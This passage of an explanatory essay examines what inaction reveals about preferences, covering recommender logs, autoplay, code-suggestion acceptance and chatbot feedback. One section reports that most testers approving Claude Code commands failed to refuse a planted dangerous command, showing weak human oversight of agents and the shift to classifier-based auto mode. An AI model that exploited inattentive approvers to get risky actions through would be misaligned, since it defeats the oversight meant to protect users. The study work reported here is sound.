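The paper's model uses a bell curve where this version has 1 − *s*. With *μ* at 50 percent, the probability that a listener knew about a track she didn't click on is 47 percent if she would probably have ignored it (*s* = 0.1) and 17 percent if she would probably have clicked on it (*s* = 0.8). So when a Radiohead fan has not played a Radiohead track, the most likely explanation under the model is that she doesn't know about it. The model can also use location, so that a New Yorker's failure to visit a restaurant is stronger evidence that it doesn't interest her if the restaurant is in New York than if it is in Las Vegas.

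The method matched or beat the earlier one on data about music, scientific papers, bookmarks and places people visited, but it can go wrong when tastes change. If the fan has grown tired of Radiohead and skips every track, the model may keep treating those tracks as unseen.

A low click rate, like a low switching rate, can mean that few people saw the item or that few wanted it. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) notes that a common way of separating the two assumes that, among people and items with the same recorded features, seeing an item is unrelated to liking it. This assumption is rarely true, and a recommender makes it less likely to be true by showing people what it predicts they will like.

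A company that records what it showed can avoid some of the guesswork about why a user didn't choose an item. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a paper about the Chinese shopping app Taobao, separates unfamiliar items that the recommender rated highly but never showed a shopper from other unfamiliar items it might suggest. Libraries often lack such records. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that a library can't conclude that nobody wants an academic ebook just because nobody has opened it, since readers may never have come across it.

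Engineers still need examples of things people don't want to train a recommender. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) describes how to pick likely candidates from the items a customer hasn't interacted with, but warns against treating them as the customer's hidden dislikes. An item can be a useful negative example in training even if the customer would have been happy to buy it.

### Songs nobody rated

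People also stay silent about things they have certainly encountered. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied a Yahoo internet radio service whose listeners could rate each song as it played. In 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. They compared the ratings from 5,400 listeners with those the same listeners had already volunteered for songs on the list.

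Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. A recommender built on the assumption that people like unrated songs as much as rated ones would have greatly overestimated how much they liked the unrated ones. The difference arose partly because listeners could steer the service toward music they liked, so they had heard more of it. But their survey answers show that they also chose which songs to rate.

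| Feeling about the song | Rate such songs very often | Rate them infrequently or less |
|---|---|---|
| Love it | 94% | 1% |
| Like it | 73% | 2% |
| Neutral | 37% | 37% |
| Don't like it | 64% | 13% |
| Hate it | 78% | 10% |

If these reports are accurate, silence after a song suggests indifference more than dislike, and is strong evidence that the listener doesn't love the song. The listeners had all agreed to take part in a study about rating songs, so other people's silence may be less informative. Marlin and colleagues found that modeling how people decide what to rate could significantly improve predictions for the random songs.

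### Watching because nothing stopped

A program can also be logged as watched because nobody changed the channel. Hu and colleagues noticed that many televisions stayed on one channel for hours, perhaps because the viewer had fallen asleep. They halved the weight of the third consecutive program after a change of channel and almost ignored the fifth.

Autoplay makes this kind of watching the default. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular American users to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 minutes less a day than those who kept it on, after adjusting for each group's earlier habits. Their sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. The effect is large, since participants had been watching about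 50 minutes a day before the study, but the sample was small and Netflix's records don't show whether anyone was awake.

A recommender should therefore give less weight to the fourth episode of an evening than to the first, which the viewer had to select. The number of episodes watched in a row is also hard to compare between people with different autoplay settings.

Leaving autoplay on was weak evidence that people liked it. Before the experiment, all participants had Netflix's autoplay on, but 62 percent disagreed that they liked content to play automatically. They could turn it off only in a web browser, and 92 percent usually watched on a smart TV. The researchers had excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, so the 62 percent doesn't apply to Netflix users in general.

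Afterward, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and a third planned to leave it off. Turning it back on requires action, so planning to do so is some evidence of a preference, although one participant explained, "I like putting things back like they were." Those who planned to leave it off may have preferred it that way or been as passive about the new setting as about the old one.

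Apps such as TikTok play videos one after another without a click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls the click rate a misleading measure of satisfaction in such feeds and predicts watch time instead. Watch time is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the video's length. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) cites work in which surveys revealed interests that watch time, likes and shares had missed.

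Engineers also use signs of disinterest. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) counts skipping a video, leaving it unfinished and scrolling quickly past it as implicit negative behavior. Scrolling past a video is better evidence of a person's preferences than not watching one that never appeared on her screen. But she may have scrolled past it because she had seen it the day before. The paper describes these signals as ambiguous, and each user in its data had hundreds of them.

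### Code suggestions that programmers ignore

AI coding assistants usually have the opposite default from autoplay. As a programmer types, the assistant shows a suggestion in gray and adds it to her file only if she presses a key to accept it. If she keeps typing, the suggestion disappears. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study of GitHub's assistant, Copilot, in which developers rejected about 70 percent of suggestions. In many of these cases, the developer probably rejected the suggestion by typing something else.

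Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor trains its assistant on such responses. In their simplified example, the assistant gets a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when she doesn't, and 0 when it shows nothing. If she would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion is worth

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

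The assistant therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. After training with a more complicated reward, it made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose 28 percent. This implies that people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and received fewer unwanted ones.

For this purpose, Cursor doesn't need to know why a programmer ignored a suggestion. The suggestion distracted her whether she disliked the code or never read it. A designer who wanted to learn what kind of code she likes would need to distinguish these cases, and some logs make that impossible. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar training system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. A programmer who is still reading a long suggestion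 therefore gets the same entry as one who has left her desk.

Acceptance can be misleading too, because people sometimes accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model, but also a 20 percent increase in the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept.

### Approving what an agent does

Besides suggesting code, a coding agent can run commands and change files, sometimes for long periods. A user can supervise it by approving each action. Until August 2026, this approval was required by default in Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the permission requests.

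Approving a request takes a deliberate keystroke, so by the usual standard it is an active choice. It could reflect careful review, trust in the agent or fatigue. A 97 percent approval rate is compatible with all three, because even a careful reviewer would approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, so they were evidently willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

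To test whether people were reviewing commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Even if testers approved every safe command, they would have been only 1.16 times (1 / 0.864) as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. Approval is therefore little better evidence that a user has judged a command to be safe than silence from someone who probably wasn't looking.

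The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which reduces the maximum ratio to 1.05. Fatigue could explain this fall, but so could trust, since testers who have seen 50 harmless requests have reason to expect another. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates also come from different people. To separate fatigue from trust, a researcher could give testers a break. If they then caught more dangerous commands, fatigue would be the more likely cause. Recording response times would also help, because half a second is too short to review a long command.

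The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default.

Data on experienced users provide better evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 to 9 percent.

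Experienced users did not interrupt less, as would be expected if they had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic suggests that they moved from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also notes that some may have changed the default because they preferred a more independent agent. The pattern could also arise because an agent that doesn't stop for approval leaves more work for the user to interrupt, or because people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who found the agent useful from the start.

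Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than disapproval. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent, stepped in because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17 percent, and had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of that drop probably reflected better work. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch an agent continuously for that long.

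On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the user first. Users whose agents ran without asking had previously chosen a setting that allowed it, but after the change they may simply have left the default in place. An analyst who compared July and September sessions without knowing about the change could easily mistake the effect of the default for a sudden increase in trust.

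The earlier records suggest that many people wanted fewer permission requests. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told the agent not to ask again about commands. These were active choices, although some people may have made them because they were tired of being asked.

### Chats that end without a complaint

Most chatbots let users rate an answer, and designers would like to learn from the many who don't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) sorts responses into four groups by whether the user liked the response and whether it was the kind that prompts her to react. If the log records only signs of approval, a response with no record may be one she disliked or one she liked without reacting.

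Silence in a log of positive reactions is weak evidence of disapproval, as it was with the dog trainers who mainly gave rewards. If 5 percent of satisfied users react and dissatisfied users never do, silence is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely from a dissatisfied user. In a log of complaints, silence is weak evidence of satisfaction. If one in ten dissatisfied users complains and satisfied users never do, silence is about 1.1 times as likely from a satisfied user.

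Some responses also attract more reactions than others. A funny poem may get more approval than a correct answer about tax, even if users value the tax answer more. The paper explains that existing methods can handle either missing negative examples or uneven reactions, but not both. Methods that handle missing negative examples often assume that reactions are a fair sample, and methods that handle uneven reactions need explicit ratings.

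When a user doesn't comment on an answer, her next message can help show whether it worked. The answer probably failed if she repeats the question in different words, but it may have worked well enough for her to continue if she adds a new requirement. Many people send no further message, and they may have found what they needed or given up.

Companies can use language models to read these logs, as Anthropic did when Claude classified the reasons for interruptions. But the models may themselves be biased toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to moral dilemmas with Americans' answers. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. In a second study,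 all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite action.

These models are now old, and giving moral advice is different from judging what a user meant by saying nothing. Still, a model with a similar tendency might answer "no" when asked whether a user was satisfied and also when asked whether she was dissatisfied. A designer can check for this by asking it both questions about the same chats.

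### What a log has to store

Suppose an assistant tells a user at nine o'clock that it will move her meeting with a colleague at noon unless she cancels. She does nothing, and the meeting moves. To interpret this, a designer needs four facts about the message:

- **What the assistant showed her.** If the message gave the new time but left out that her colleague could no longer attend, her silence doesn't show that she accepted his absence.
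- **How long it was on her screen.** If it never appeared, her silence is no evidence at all. If it was open for a minute, she probably read it.
- **Which option was preselected.** If the assistant had needed her confirmation to move the meeting, the same silence would have been weak evidence that she wanted to keep the old time.
- **What declining would have cost her.** Canceling might take one tap, or it might mean writing an awkward message to her colleague.

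The last of these can matter as much as attention. In the earlier example of the omission formula, there was a 90 percent chance that a person had considered the choice, and 80 percent of those who considered it and wanted to leave did so. Staying therefore favored the default by a ratio of 3.4. If canceling is so awkward that only 20 percent of the users who read the message and object would do it, the ratio falls below 1.2.

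Time on screen is a rough guide to attention, since a message can stay open on an unattended phone. Designers can calibrate it with occasional random checks, as Anthropic did with its altered commands and Marlin and colleagues did with their random songs. The assistant could sometimes ask directly whether the user wants the meeting moved, and the designer could compare the answers with what similar users did when silence counted as approval.

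Such a log doesn't need to include everything a person might have done. The television data had about 5 billion pairs of viewers and programs, but a modern service could limit its log to the programs it displayed to each viewer. Detailed records of what people look at and for how long are also sensitive, so a company might keep them for only a small random sample of messages and use that sample to estimate how often people notice the rest.
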